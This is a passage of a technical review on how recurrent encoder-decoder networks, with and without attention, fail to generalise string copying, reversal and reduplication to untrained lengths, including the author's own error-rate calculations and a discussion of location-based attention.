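| Total reduplication | yes | 100.00 / 99.71 / 42.34 | 100.00 / 99.77 / 23.23 | 99.99 / 99.64 / 20.31 |
| Total reduplication | no | 15.22 / 5.60 / 0.00 | 90.57 / 50.76 / 4.39 | 93.51 / 55.17 / 6.18 |
| Quadratic copying | yes | 2.43 / 1.99 / 1.36 | 79.84 / 67.75 / 8.20 | 82.73 / 73.89 / 6.07 |
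| Quadratic copying | no | 1.62 / 0.61 / 0.00 | 49.29 / 27.76 / 0.85 | 67.29 / 38.03 / 0.18 |

Every network did worse on strings of untrained lengths than on new strings of the trained lengths. The drop, averaged over the four functions, was at least 31 percentage points for each type of network.

With attention, the networks got more than 99.6% of new strings right at the trained lengths for every function except quadratic copying. The test strings at other lengths differ from these only in length, so length must cause the drop in accuracy. Without attention, the networks had trouble even at the trained lengths. The LSTM copied all of its training strings correctly but only 77.57% of new strings of the same lengths, so it had partly memorised the training set.

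The networks without attention also failed on strings shorter than those in training. Strings of 1 to 5 letters made up a quarter of the test at untrained lengths. The LSTM copied 10.01% of the strings in that test, so it copied at most about 40% of the short ones. It copied almost twice that share of strings of 6 to 15 letters.

The simple RNN without attention is the extreme case, copying 42.82% of new strings of 6 to 15 letters but 0.00% of strings at untrained lengths. The 5,000 test strings of length one are the 26 letters repeated about 192 times each, so copying even one of the 26 correctly would have raised the score to 0.19%. The network therefore failed on every one-letter string, although it could copy some strings of ten or so letters. Wang explains the limited generalisation with the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, in which accuracy falls as the output gets longer. This formula cannot explain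 failures on strings shorter than those in training, since shorter outputs give the network fewer chances to err.

### Long strings at lengths included in training

In models without attention, accuracy also fell as strings got longer within the training range of 6 to 15 letters. Other experiments found the same effect and help explain it.

In *Probing RNN Encoder-Decoder Generalization of Subregular Functions using Reduplication*, Nelson, Dolatian and colleagues (2020) trained encoder-decoder models to double the words of artificial languages. A small language had 10 speech sounds and words of 3 to 9 sounds, while a large one had 26 sounds and words of 3 to 15. The GRU without attention doubled 70.5% of new words correctly in the small language and 21.1% in the large one. With attention, both the GRU and the simple RNN scored at least 98.5% in both languages.

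Nelson and colleagues varied alphabet size and word length separately, using a simpler pattern that repeats only the first two sounds of a word. Both affected the accuracy of the GRU without attention. With the alphabet fixed at 26 sounds, its accuracy was close to perfect when the longest words had 5 sounds, but only about 60% when they had 10. The researchers attribute the drop to the bottleneck between encoder and decoder, because the decoder has to produce the entire word from a single vector.

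The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* measures the bottleneck more directly in its section *Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. For each string length, it trains a separate GRU encoder-decoder to reverse random strings from a 16-letter alphabet, then tests the network at that length. The decoder receives the correct previous letters, so an early mistake cannot affect later predictions. With a state of 64 numbers, the networks got 99% of letters right at length 8, about 74% at length 16, 41% at length 32 and 27% at length 64. A state of 256 numbers raised these figures to 100%, 99%, 80% and 51%.

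The share of wrong letters rose steeply, even though none of these strings had an unfamiliar length. A lack of raw storage capacity cannot be the cause, since a string of 16 such letters carries 64 bits and the smaller state occupies 2,048 bits. However, each network had only 1,000 training steps, and longer training might have improved the results. Wang's networks without attention probably struggled with strings of 16 to 30 letters both because the lengths were new and because the strings were harder to store. The networks with attention do not depend on one vector in the same way, so their results are better evidence about the effect of new lengths.

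### Why reversal is easier than copying

For all three types of network without attention, quadratic copying was the hardest function, followed by total reduplication, copying and reversal. At the trained lengths, the LSTM scored 38.03%, 55.17%, 77.57% and 92.85% respectively. Output length can account for part of this order. Inputs average 10.5 letters, while outputs average about 21 letters in total reduplication and about 119 in quadratic copying. But copying and reversal have outputs of equal length, so output length doesn't explain why copying was harder than reversal.

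Reversal is harder than copying for finite-state transducers. Wang had nonetheless predicted that reversal would be easier for encoder-decoder models, because a model reversing a string writes some letters soon after reading them.

Short waits help the network learn because gradient descent has to carry the error in an output letter back through every step to the matching input letter. This error signal can shrink or grow exponentially along the way, and in either case the network learns little from it. A signal that crosses only one or three steps usually remains useful, so the weights can start to improve.

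Differences between network types support this account. Gates help a network preserve values over many steps, so a network without gates should benefit most from short waits. The simple RNN, which has no gates, scored 57 points higher on reversal than on copying at the trained lengths, compared with 18 points for the GRU and 15 for the LSTM. This evidence is indirect because Wang did not vary the waits while keeping the function the same.

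Wang also points out that the order resembles the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks sets of strings by the kind of grammar needed to generate them. Each function can be turned into such a set by writing its input and output with a marker between them. Reversal produces strings such as abc#cba, which form a context-free language. A machine with a stack can check them by storing the letters before the marker and then removing them in reverse order. Copying produces strings such as abc#abc, for which a stack returns the letters in the wrong order. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (2024) calls this set a classic example of a mildly context-sensitive language, a class above the context-free languages. It also cites work by DuSell and Chiang in which LSTMs struggled with a version of the same set, so the difficulty is not limited to encoder-decoder models.

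The hierarchy correctly places reversal below copying, and it places quadratic copying, whose language is fully context-sensitive, above both. It does not separate copying from total reduplication, because strings such as abc#abcabc also form a mildly context-sensitive language. The longer output of total reduplication is a simpler explanation for the order of those two tasks.

With attention, the networks were so accurate on the three easier functions that their scores could not be used to rank the functions by difficulty. Wang therefore retrained them with hidden states of only 16, 32 and 64 numbers. Total reduplication needed a larger state than copying or reversal. At size 16, the simple RNN and the LSTM learned copying better than reversal, whereas without attention they had learned reversal better. Wang had expected attention to make the two about equally hard, and does not explain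 the result.

### The simple RNN on reversal and quadratic copying

The simple RNN was the weakest of the three networks on most tasks without attention, but it was the best at reversal. Without attention, it reversed 99.55% of new strings at trained lengths, compared with 92.85% for the LSTM and 88.46% for the GRU. With attention, it reversed 40.14% of strings at untrained lengths, compared with 25.79% for the LSTM and 23.54% for the GRU. When Wang repeated the comparison in follow-up experiments on attention, the worst simple RNN still beat the best GRU and LSTM at untrained lengths if the hidden state had at least 32 numbers.

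The simple RNN's advantage on reversal at untrained lengths is less certain without attention. Over three runs, it averaged 19.92% with a standard deviation of 4.61 points, and the GRU averaged 19.04%. The simple RNN also does not generalise better on every function. With attention, it did much better than the other networks on total reduplication at untrained lengths in the main experiment, but worse on copying. Wang does not explain why the simple RNN does well on reversal.

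On quadratic copying, the simple RNN could not fit even the training set, where its best score was 2.43%, with attention. Enlarging that network to about 2.6 million weights raised the score only to 3.43%, and an even larger network without attention, with about five million weights, scored 0.00%. Yet the original network with attention wrote the correct symbol at 98.22% of positions on new strings of the same lengths as those in training. Wang concludes that it learned to repeat the input but not to count the copies, so it did not stop at the right point. A further test that required 40 copies of every input supports this. With attention, the GRU and the LSTM reached about 80% on the training set, which suggests that they could count to some extent.

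### Sorting

All four functions require the decoder to reproduce the letters in an order that depends on their positions in the input. Wang also trained the networks to sort letters into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. A network can sort "bac" without knowing which letter came first, because it needs only to count how often each letter occurs and then write the letters out in the required order.

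At trained lengths, the GRU and the LSTM sorted at least 99.1% of new strings correctly in both ascending and descending order, with or without attention. The simple RNN did about as well with attention, but without it sorted only 6.48% of strings correctly in ascending order and 0.49% in descending order. Wang suggests that the GRU and the LSTM sorted by counting, which would explain why they hardly needed attention, but Wang did not examine the hidden states for such counts.

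Even so, the networks failed on most strings of untrained lengths. On ascending order, the GRU without attention did best, at 42.72%, and adding attention lowered this to 31.06%. On descending order, no network exceeded 37.1%. The networks therefore fail at untrained lengths even when the task does not require them to remember the order of the letters. Those without attention failed despite having almost no trouble at the trained lengths, whereas networks without attention that were trained to copy had trouble there too.

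### Lengths between and beyond those in training

In preliminary work on copying and reversal, Wang trained networks with attention on strings of 11 to 30 and 41 to 60 letters. The networks handled strings of 31 to 40 letters correctly, although they had never trained on those lengths, but failed on strings of more than 60 letters.

This result shows that the networks do not learn a separate procedure for each length in the training data, since they would then have had none for 35 letters. It also shows that such networks can handle strings longer than any in the main experiment, where accuracy mostly broke down between 16 and 30 letters. That breakdown evidently occurred because those lengths were outside the training range, not because they were too long for this type of network. The networks can apparently interpolate between training lengths but cannot extrapolate far beyond the longest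 one. Wang reports the finding in a footnote without accuracy figures, so it is unclear how sharply performance fell after 60 letters.

Accuracy within the trained range is also a poor guide to which network will do best outside it. When the networks with attention fitted the training set almost perfectly, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.12 points on new strings of trained lengths, but between 1.56 and 10.03 points at untrained lengths. The spread was largest for the simple RNN on total reduplication. Its three runs, which used the same data and settings, averaged 99.79% at trained lengths and 34.98% at untrained lengths.

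Wang's explanation is that many settings of a large network's weights fit the training strings but behave differently from one another on strings of other lengths. Training can end at any of these settings.

Wang also found that networks whose accuracy varied more between runs on the training set varied more on new strings of trained lengths (Spearman's rank correlation 0.89). The correlation between variation on the training set and variation at untrained lengths was −0.52. The negative sign is probably due at least as much to the limits of the accuracy scale as to learning. For example, the simple RNN without attention varied widely in how well it copied its training strings but scored zero at untrained lengths in all three runs. The spread among networks that fit the training set perfectly is clearer evidence.

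### New symbols

A network can also fail to generalise because it meets an unfamiliar symbol. Wang's test strings use the same 26 letters as the training strings, so this cannot explain the failures at new lengths. Prickett, Traylor and Pater (2022), in *Learning reduplication with a neural network that lacks explicit variables*, tested networks on new symbols at a fixed length. They trained LSTM encoder-decoders without attention to double a syllable, such as turning "ba" into "baba". Every input had two speech sounds and every output four.

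The networks represented each sound as a list of features, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate, with each feature set to 1 or −1. They could potentially handle a new sound if its features were familiar. Prickett and colleagues ran 25 simulations for each test and counted a simulation as a success only if every feature in the output had the right sign.

| What the training data left out | Successes without dropout | Successes with dropout |
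|---|---|---|
| One syllable made of familiar sounds | 22 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| One consonant with familiar feature values | 6 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| One feature value | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, here with a probability of 75%, so that the network doesn't rely too much on any one of them. It made the networks much better at doubling new consonants, but no setting helped them with a new feature value. For example, a network trained only on oral consonants never learned to double "n", which is nasal.

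The pattern is similar to Wang's results on length. A new consonant combines feature values that appeared in training, much as a length of 35 lies between trained lengths, and networks could often handle both. A new feature value, like a length of more than 60, lies outside the training data. Generalizing to new sounds or letters is nonetheless a separate ability from generalizing to new lengths. The networks of Prickett and colleagues always produced four sounds, so their success with new consonants does not show that they could double a longer word. Wang's networks have a separate embedding for each letter, with no shared features, so they would have no basis for copying a letter that was absent from training.

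### Other training choices and later experiments

Wang tried only one main set of training settings because computing resources were limited, and acknowledges that other choices might have changed the negative results. The experiment leaves open whether deeper networks, or encoders that read the string in both directions, would generalise further. It also did not test longer training for networks with attention, because most of them met the stopping rule early. On reversal, the simple RNN with attention took 30 epochs on average. Wang also did not look for versions of a network that did better at untrained lengths than the version with the best development score.

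More training did make a large difference in one case. With three times as many training strings and three times as many epochs, the simple RNN without attention improved from 5.60% to 84.93% on total reduplication at trained lengths, but its score at untrained lengths stayed at 0.00%. Its low score at trained lengths in the main experiment therefore reflected insufficient training and does not show that the network cannot learn the function at all.

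Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, searched for good settings for one-layer encoder-decoders without attention. They trained the models to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words, written as strings of speech sounds. The best LSTM learned every training word with a state of only 128 numbers, whereas the simple RNN never learned them all, even with more training. The LSTM also repeated 97.25% of 400 invented words correctly. It made no mistakes on invented words of fewer than seven sounds, and it made more errors in the middle of a word than near the beginning or end.

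This is much better than the 77.57% that Wang's LSTM without attention achieved on new strings, but the comparison is not fair. The training set was far larger, with a million samples. The invented words had ordinary English lengths and followed English sound patterns, which makes the next sound easier to predict than a random letter. The experiment shows that a well-tuned LSTM can copy without attention at familiar lengths, and that its errors still increase as words get longer.

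*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) tested networks on fifteen tasks, including reversing and duplicating a string. Nineteen LSTM training runs succeeded at the trained lengths, and twelve of these also succeeded on longer strings. All twelve were on tasks that need only a fixed amount of memory, such as deciding whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. No LSTM learned to reverse or duplicate strings longer than those it was trained on, tasks where the amount to remember grows with the string's length.

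*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) examined a network that learns to infer new rules from a few examples. Its training rules produced outputs of two to eight words, and it failed on rules with shorter or longer outputs, even when the rule only required it to copy or repeat its input. Changing the mix of lengths in training changed which rules it could learn, but when every length from two to eight had an equal share, it struggled to generalise at all.

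In these experiments, a longer input usually means a longer output, so the network has both more to remember and more chances to make a mistake. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) separates these two effects with a task in which the network must reproduce ten marked symbols from a long string, so the output length stays the same as the input grows. Two networks with recurrent states, trained on strings of length 256, had a median error rate below 1% per symbol up to length 1,024. On still longer strings their errors increased, and both eventually failed. Since the output length n in (1 − ε)ⁿ is constant in this test, the loss of accuracy must come from a rise in the per-symbol error rate ε.

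## Whether a constant error rate fits the measured accuracies

Wang explained the failures on long strings with the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ but did not fit it to the results, though the published accuracies are detailed enough to test it. If ε, the chance that a symbol is wrong when all the symbols before it are right, is the same at every length, then a network's accuracy at 6 to 15 letters determines its accuracy at 16 to 30. A network that scores below this prediction must have a higher error rate on the longer strings. The calculations below use Wang's figures but are not in Wang's paper.

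### Copying without attention

The LSTM without attention copied 77.57% of new strings of 6 to 15 letters. With the stop symbol, these outputs have 7 to 16 symbols, and the test has equally many strings of each length, so a constant ε must satisfy

[(1 − ε)⁷ + (1 − ε)⁸ + … + (1 − ε)¹⁶] / 10 = 0.7757

The solution is about 2.2%. At that rate, accuracy should be 68% at 16 letters and 50% at 30, with an average of 58.9% over the whole range from 16 to 30. On strings of 1 to 5 letters it should average 91.5%. Short strings make up a quarter of the test at untrained lengths, so the predicted score is

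¼ × 91.5% + ¾ × 58.9% = 67.0%

The LSTM scored 10.01% overall. Wang gives no separate figures for short and long strings, but even if the network failed on every short string, it copied at most 10.01 / 0.75 = 13.3% of the long ones. For accuracy to be that low, a constant error rate across the long strings would have to be at least 8.3% per symbol, nearly four times the rate at trained lengths. If the rate had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen 19 points on the long strings, from 77.6% to 58.9%, but it fell at least 64.

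Perhaps ε was already rising within the trained range, since a network without attention has more to store when the string is longer. If ε grows in proportion to the number of letters, the same 77.57% implies a rate of about 1.2% at 6 letters and 3% at 15. If that trend continued, the network would copy about a third of the strings of 16 to 30 letters. That is still more than twice the ceiling, so a proportional rise doesn't explain the result either.

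### Copying with attention

The gap is much larger for the GRU with attention, which copied 100.00% of 50,000 new strings at the trained lengths. That figure is rounded to two decimals, so at most two strings failed. Two errors in the 575,000 output symbols these strings required is a rate of 0.00035%, so ε was below about 0.0005%. At 0.0005%, or even at twice that to allow for sampling error, the network should copy more than 99.9% of strings of 16 to 30 letters.

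The model scored 37.41% at untrained lengths, so it copied at most 49.9% of the long strings, and only 16.5% if it also copied every short one. These figures require error rates on long strings of 2.9% and 7.4% per symbol, respectively. Even the lower rate is more than 5,000 times the rate at trained lengths, which is so small that compounding it over longer strings explains almost none of the failures.

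The table repeats the calculation for other networks. Total reduplication has 2n + 1 output symbols for n letters.

| Function | Network | Attention | Accuracy at trained lengths | Implied ε | Predicted at untrained lengths | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | LSTM | no | 77.57% | 2.2% | 67% | 10.01% |
| Identity | Simple RNN | no | 42.82% | 7.3% | 31% | 0.00% |
| Identity | GRU | yes | 100.00% | under 0.0005% | over 99.9% | 37.41% |
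| Reversal | LSTM | no | 92.85% | 0.64% | 89% | 12.42% |
| Reversal | Simple RNN | no | 99.55% | 0.04% | 99% | 23.89% |
| Total reduplication | LSTM | no | 55.17% | 2.7% | 42% | 6.18% |
| Total reduplication | LSTM | yes | 99.64% | 0.02% | 99% | 20.31% |

The predicted accuracy is far too high in every row. It is also far too high for an older experiment, in which Grefenstette and colleagues' LSTM copied 98% of strings of 8 to 64 symbols but 1% of strings of 65 to 128 symbols. A constant error rate implies about 95% for the longer strings.

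### How far the figures can be trusted

Wang's scores come from the best of three runs, but the averages support the same conclusion. The LSTM without attention, for example, averaged 76.97% at trained lengths and 10.02% at untrained ones. Sampling error is also small with 5,000 strings per length.

A more serious limitation is that the untrained lengths include short strings, on which some networks also fail. The simple RNN without attention copied none of the short strings, although its implied error rate of 7.3% predicts 74% accuracy at 1 to 5 letters. Its error rate therefore rises on both sides of the trained range. The rates calculated for 16 to 30 letters are also minimums, because some or all of a network's score may come from the short strings.

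Separate scores at a few lengths would allow a cleaner test. In *Monotonic Location Attention for Length Generalization*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) trained models to copy strings of 5 to 10 digits and tested them on separate sets of 2,000 strings with 15, 30 and 100 digits. If the error rate is constant, a model that copies 90% of the 15-digit strings should copy 82% of the 30-digit strings and 51% of the 100-digit ones. A lower score at 30 or 100 digits would mean the error rate had risen.

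### Where in the output the first error comes

The error rate can also rise from one symbol to the next within a single output. Wang's first n-symbol accuracy, the share of the target that the network writes correctly before its first error, gives some evidence of this. For the LSTM copying without attention, it was 90.58% at trained lengths. Fully correct outputs count as 100%, so the average x for failed outputs follows from

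77.57% + 22.43% × x = 90.58%

Among the strings the LSTM got wrong, 58% had their first error in the second half of the output. With a constant error rate, this share would be below 50%, because a first error would never be more likely at a later position than at an earlier one. This holds even if some strings are harder than others, as long as the rate is constant within each string. The LSTM's error rate therefore rose along the output, even on strings of lengths it was trained on.

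The same calculation gives 51% for the GRU without attention and 29% for the simple RNN, so late errors are not typical of every copying network. For reversal, it gives 67% for the LSTM and 68% for the GRU. Late errors are easier to explain in reversal because the network has to store the last letters of a reversed string longest.

The GRU with attention and Grefenstette and colleagues' LSTM both began long copies well and then became less reliable. Beyond the trained lengths, the GRU got on average 60% of the way through the copies it failed. The LSTM shows the pattern more strongly. It got halfway through the longer strings on average, whereas a constant error rate high enough to ruin 99% of those outputs would have produced the first error after about a fifth of the string.

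### Gradual and sudden declines

In Wang's plots of accuracy at each input length, the accuracy of networks without attention declines almost steadily within the trained range. A constant error rate would produce such a decline, although a slowly rising rate would look similar. The accuracy of the GRU with attention falls much more abruptly. It miscopied at most two strings across all trained lengths, so it copied at least 99.96% of the 15-letter strings correctly. Over the next fifteen lengths, its accuracy averaged at most 49.9%. Under a constant rate, each added letter would multiply accuracy by 1 − ε, which for this network is a loss of less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

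*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) measures the error rate more directly, in newer models that copy natural text. The models receive the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one mistake cannot cause another. After training on copying, a model with standard softmax attention predicted every token correctly for source texts up to 4,096 tokens long, but only 3% of tokens at 8,192. A model with linear attention, which compresses the text into a state of fixed size much as a recurrent network does, lost accuracy gradually, from 99.8% at 4,096 tokens to 62% at 16,384. Further training on sources of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens raised its accuracy at 16,384 to 98%. At 32,768 tokens, twice the longest source in that training, its accuracy was 77%.

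Even a small error rate per token compounds over a long text. The linear-attention model has an error rate of 0.2% at 4,096 tokens. If that rate were constant across the text, the model would finish only 0.998⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 0.03%, of its copies without a mistake.

### Repeating without counting

On quadratic copying, the constant-rate formula fails even at the trained lengths. The correct output for an input of n letters has n² + 1 symbols, or 37 for 6 letters and 226 for 15. On new strings of the trained lengths, the simple RNN with attention matched the target at 98.22% of positions. If each symbol independently had a 1.78% chance of being wrong, the network would get 51% of outputs fully right at 6 letters and 1.7% at 15, for an average of 19% across the trained lengths. The measured share of fully correct outputs was 1.99%.

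The stop symbol can explain most of this difference. A network that wrote every letter correctly but always missed the stop symbol would have an average overlap of 98.9%, close to the measured figure, and a full-sequence accuracy of zero. The position of the first error also fits this explanation. If errors were spread evenly, the network would get 45% of the target right on average before its first mistake, but the simple RNN got 85.39% right. That is still below 98.9%, so the network must also have made some mistakes before the stop symbol. During training, first n-symbol accuracy came close to 100% within 100 epochs, while full-sequence accuracy stayed low.

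Overlap is also a poor guide to ε because it counts errors after the first one. The GRU with attention had almost the same overlap on this task, 98.60%, but got 67.75% of outputs fully right. If its errors had been spread evenly, about 25% would have been fully right. The GRU's errors were concentrated in a third of the outputs, while the simple RNN made at least one error in nearly every output.

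Wang tested whether the simple RNN was counting at all by comparing the networks' outputs with a target of 40 copies. No training target had more than 15 copies, and the input contained no instruction to write 40. No network matched the whole target. On inputs of 6 to 15 letters, the three original simple RNNs matched the first 68% to 84% of the target, and three enlarged versions matched 82% to 96%. The GRUs and LSTMs matched only 25% to 27%.

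For the GRUs and LSTMs, the low score suggests they were counting. A network that correctly writes n copies and stops matches about n/40 of the target, which averages 26% over these lengths. The simple RNNs instead kept repeating the input long after they should have stopped. At untrained lengths, correct counting would average 45%, but no GRU exceeded 24% and no LSTM exceeded 9%, because they either stopped much too early or made other mistakes first.

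The best of the enlarged simple RNNs could write outputs much longer than any in training with few errors, as long as the input had a familiar length. Forty copies of its inputs come to 420 letters on average, compared with a maximum of 225 in training. It was correct for 96.20% of the target before its first error, which corresponds to a constant error rate of about 0.02% per symbol. On inputs of untrained lengths, the share correct before the first error fell to 80.81%. However, repetition may be unusually easy to continue, and the other five simple RNNs did worse.

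Wang concludes that simple RNN encoder-decoders cannot count the input length. None of the six in the experiments learned to do so, including the three with more weights, but they all used much the same training procedure. Another version of Wang's paper includes a task in which one to three marker symbols give the number of extra copies to write. There, the simple RNN with attention had a first n-symbol accuracy of 99.97% at the trained lengths. Since no target had more than 61 symbols, at least about 98% of its outputs must have been fully right, with the stop symbol in the correct place. It could therefore stop after the right number of copies when that number was small and given in the input, but it did not learn to work out the number from the length of the string.

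Much larger models can have similar trouble. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) finds that leading language models which copy random strings accurately fail on repetitive ones. The last few letters of a random string usually identify the model's place in the source, but in a string of identical letters the model has to track its position some other way. When asked to copy 300 b's, the language model Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters.

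## What attention changes and what it leaves unchanged

In Wang's experiments, attention made the string functions much easier to learn but left the networks unreliable on long strings. Wang attributes this to the models still being autoregressive. That cannot be the whole reason, because other recurrent networks that also generate one symbol at a time have copied strings ten times as long as any in their training data, using a form of attention that tracks position.

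### How much a fixed state can hold

A network without attention might fail on long strings simply because they don't fit in its state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a limit of this kind for any model with a memory of fixed size. Let S be the set of states that the memory can be in, |S| their number, D the number of letters in the alphabet and L the length of the string. If every string is equally likely, the chance that the model copies it wrongly is at least

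1 − |S| / D^L

The proof is a counting argument. Once a greedy model has read the string, its state determines its whole output, because each state determines the next letter, and the state and that letter determine the next state. Two strings that leave the model in the same state therefore get the same output, which can be right for only one of them. A model with |S| states can copy at most |S| of the D^L strings of length L over an alphabet of D letters. With 8 states and a two-letter alphabet, for example, it copies at most 8 of the 32 strings of length five. The theorem is about a single network that reads and then writes, but the argument also covers an encoder-decoder without attention, because the decoder receives only the encoder's last state.

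For Wang's networks, the limit set by fixed memory is more than a hundred times the lengths at which they failed. A state of 512 numbers with 32 bits each holds 16,384 bits, and 30 random letters need about 141. By the formula, perfect copying is possible up to 3,485 letters. Beyond that, accuracy must fall exponentially. It can be at most about 30% at 3,486 letters, and each further letter divides that maximum by 26.

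A trained network probably cannot use all 32 bits of every number. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) counts states much more strictly, by considering what happens as a network's weights become very large. Each unit of a simple RNN then settles at either −1 or 1. Even so, 512 units have 2⁵¹² possible states, enough to give every string of 108 letters its own state.

The network therefore has enough capacity for 30 letters, but the code it has learned fails at that length. This code is the way its states represent strings and its decoder reads them back. Jelassi and colleagues likewise point out that a large model's state may have room for an input that the model has not learned to store there.

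Jelassi and colleagues trained an LSTM, several Transformers and Mamba, a newer model that also carries a state of fixed size, to copy strings of up to 50 letters until every model did so perfectly. They then tested strings of up to 1,000 letters. The accuracy of the LSTM and Mamba dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while that of the Transformers generally declined more gradually. The LSTM had four layers of 1,024 units, so its hidden states alone had room for about 131,000 bits, far more than the 4,700 needed for a string of 1,000 letters.

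Models with a fixed state sometimes handled longer inputs well. In another experiment, models trained on strings of up to 30 letters received a string and a short key, and had to find the key in the string and write the letters that followed it. LSTM and Mamba generalised perfectly to longer strings when the key came first, since they could compare each letter with the key while reading and ignore the rest. When the key came after the string, they had to store the whole string first and did poorly beyond the trained lengths.

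### What attention gains in training

With attention, the memory grows with the input because the encoder adds one hidden state for every letter. Merrill shows that the number of distinguishable memories then grows exponentially with the length of the string, as copying requires. But the context vector that the decoder receives at each step still has a fixed size and can take far fewer values, so the decoder has to retrieve the right letter each time.

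Attention makes learning much easier. Wang compared networks with and without attention on total reduplication, under conditions that favoured those without it. The networks with attention had 2,500 training strings, a hidden state of 128 numbers and up to 500 epochs. The others had 30,000 strings, a hidden state of 512 numbers, roughly nine times as many parameters and up to 1,500 epochs. The networks with attention still did better on every comparison. The table gives full-sequence accuracy in percent.

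| Network | Trained lengths, with attention | Trained lengths, without | Untrained lengths, with attention | Untrained lengths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RNN | 99.20 | 84.93 | 35.20 | 0.00 |
| GRU | 99.53 | 90.21 | 14.07 | 5.10 |
| LSTM | 99.58 | 91.86 | 19.37 | 4.54 |

The extra training helped the networks without attention, but only at the trained lengths. There, the LSTM's accuracy rose 37 points from the 55.17% it scored in the main experiment. At untrained lengths, its accuracy fell from 6.18% to 4.54%. More examples of 6 to 15 letters apparently taught it to store strings of those lengths better, but not longer ones.

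Attention also reduces the number of training examples that larger models need. Jelassi and colleagues found that an LSTM needed about a hundred times as many examples as a Transformer to learn to copy strings of up to 30 letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, the LSTM did not learn the task at all within the training they gave it.

Nelson and colleagues trained a simple RNN with attention to copy a word's first two syllables to the front of the word, so that "pastapo" becomes "pastapastapo". As the network wrote the output, the largest attention weight moved along the first five sounds of the input, returned to the beginning and then moved along the whole word. They compare this movement to that of a two-way transducer. On this task, networks with attention got at least 99% of new words right, compared with 79% at best for those without. However, the new words had the same range of lengths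 as the training words, so the experiment does not show whether the weights would move correctly along words longer than those in training.

Attention may not help recurrent networks reverse strings longer than those they were trained on. Merrill trained small LSTM encoder-decoders to reverse 800 random strings of zeros and ones with an average length of 10, then tested them on strings with an average length of 50. At the trained lengths, the best of ten runs scored 100.0% with attention and 94.0% without it. On the longer strings, the scores were 51.7% with attention and 51.6% without it, even though attention had given the network enough memory for strings of that length. Merrill does not define the accuracy measure, but if it is the share of correct symbols, both networks did about as well as guessing on the longer strings.

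### How the decoder finds the next letter

To copy a string with attention, the decoder must put the weight on the right letter. It can find that letter by content or by position, but both methods can fail on longer strings.

Suppose a network uses content-based attention to copy "takam". It has written "ta" and must now write k. If each encoder state records the previous letter as well as the current one, the decoder can search the input for a letter that follows an a. But both k and m follow an a, so their encoder states get equal scores, the softmax gives each a weight of about one half, and the context vector is a blend of k and m. If the decoder writes m, it has skipped two letters. Matching the previous two letters instead of one solves the problem here, since only k comes after "ta".

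A longer string contains more repetitions, so it takes more letters to identify a place in it. Jelassi and colleagues construct a Transformer that copies a string by matching the last n letters it wrote to the same letters in the original. Its chance of failure is below the chance that some stretch of n letters occurs twice, which is less than L²/Dⁿ for a random string of L letters drawn from an alphabet of D. With a 26-letter alphabet and n = 5, this bound is 0.02% for strings of 50 letters and 8.4% for strings of 1,000. The bound grows with the square of the length because a longer string has more letters to copy and more places with which the model can confuse each one. In the formula (1 − ε)^L, the error rate ε therefore rises with length.

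A trained Transformer behaved much like this construction. Inserting a second copy of a stretch of up to four letters into the strings hardly changed its accuracy, but repeating stretches of five or more letters lowered it. This was the study's best model on long strings, with nearly perfect copying up to 1,000 letters after training on 50. Its design forced some parts of the attention mechanism to use only the last few symbols, which makes the construction's matching easier to learn.

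A recurrent network can also find its place by counting. The encoder's state after the seventh letter can contain the number seven in some form, and the decoder's state can contain the number of letters written so far. The scoring formula can then give the highest score to the encoder state whose count fits the decoder's. In *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019), Dubois, Dagan and colleagues argue that ordinary attention learns positions through such an internal counter, and that the counter is unlikely to work beyond the trained lengths.

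A network trained on strings of up to 15 letters may fail to copy 20 if the count in its encoder's state stops rising at 15. The states for letters 15 to 20 then all contain the same count. The decoder copies the first 14 letters correctly, but at the fifteenth, those six states have the same score. Each gets a weight of one sixth, so the context vector is a blend of six letters. The error rate jumps from almost zero to nearly that of guessing, although the decoder has made no earlier mistake.

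This account fits two of Wang's results. The accuracy of the GRU with attention fell abruptly just beyond the longest trained length. Networks trained on strings of 11 to 30 and 41 to 60 letters could also handle strings of 31 to 40 letters, but not strings longer than 60. Their training had covered positions 31 to 40, inside the longer strings, but no position after the sixtieth. Neither result proves that the networks count, since other position codes could fail in the same way.

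More direct evidence comes from a task in which the correct place to attend is known at every step. Dubois and colleagues trained GRU encoder-decoders to apply a series of lookup tables, each of which turns a three-bit string into another one. Given "000 t1 t2", the network writes 000, then the result of applying t1 to 000, then the result of applying t2 to that. As in copying, the attention weight should move one place to the right at each step. Training inputs had one to four tables, and the longer test inputs had five to nine.

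Dubois and colleagues measured the squared distance between the actual and the correct attention, averaged over this task and two harder variants. For additive attention, which Wang used, the distance was 3.1 at trained lengths, 8.4 with one extra table and 34.8 with five. Part of this rise occurs because attention can be further off in a longer input. But with the attention mechanism that Dubois and colleagues designed, the distance rose only from 2.1 to 6.7 on the same inputs.

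### Building position into attention

Dubois and colleagues wanted a mechanism in which every number the network must produce for a long string has already occurred in training. Their location attention places the letters of an input of any length on a scale from 0 to 1. For five letters, the positions are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The mechanism stores the average position of the previous step's attention. At each output step, the network determines whether to start from that position and how many places to move.

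To copy the fourth letter of five, the network outputs an instruction to keep the previous position, 0.5, and move one place. The attention mechanism uses the input's length to convert one place into 0.25, which moves the centre of attention to 0.75. The weights follow a bell curve around this centre. At its narrowest, the curve has a standard deviation of 0.27 divided by the length, here 0.054, so each neighbouring letter gets about 0.002% as much weight as the fourth. On a very long string, each neighbour still gets about 0.1% as much weight as the letter being copied. The network gives the same instruction at the fourth letter and at the ninetieth.

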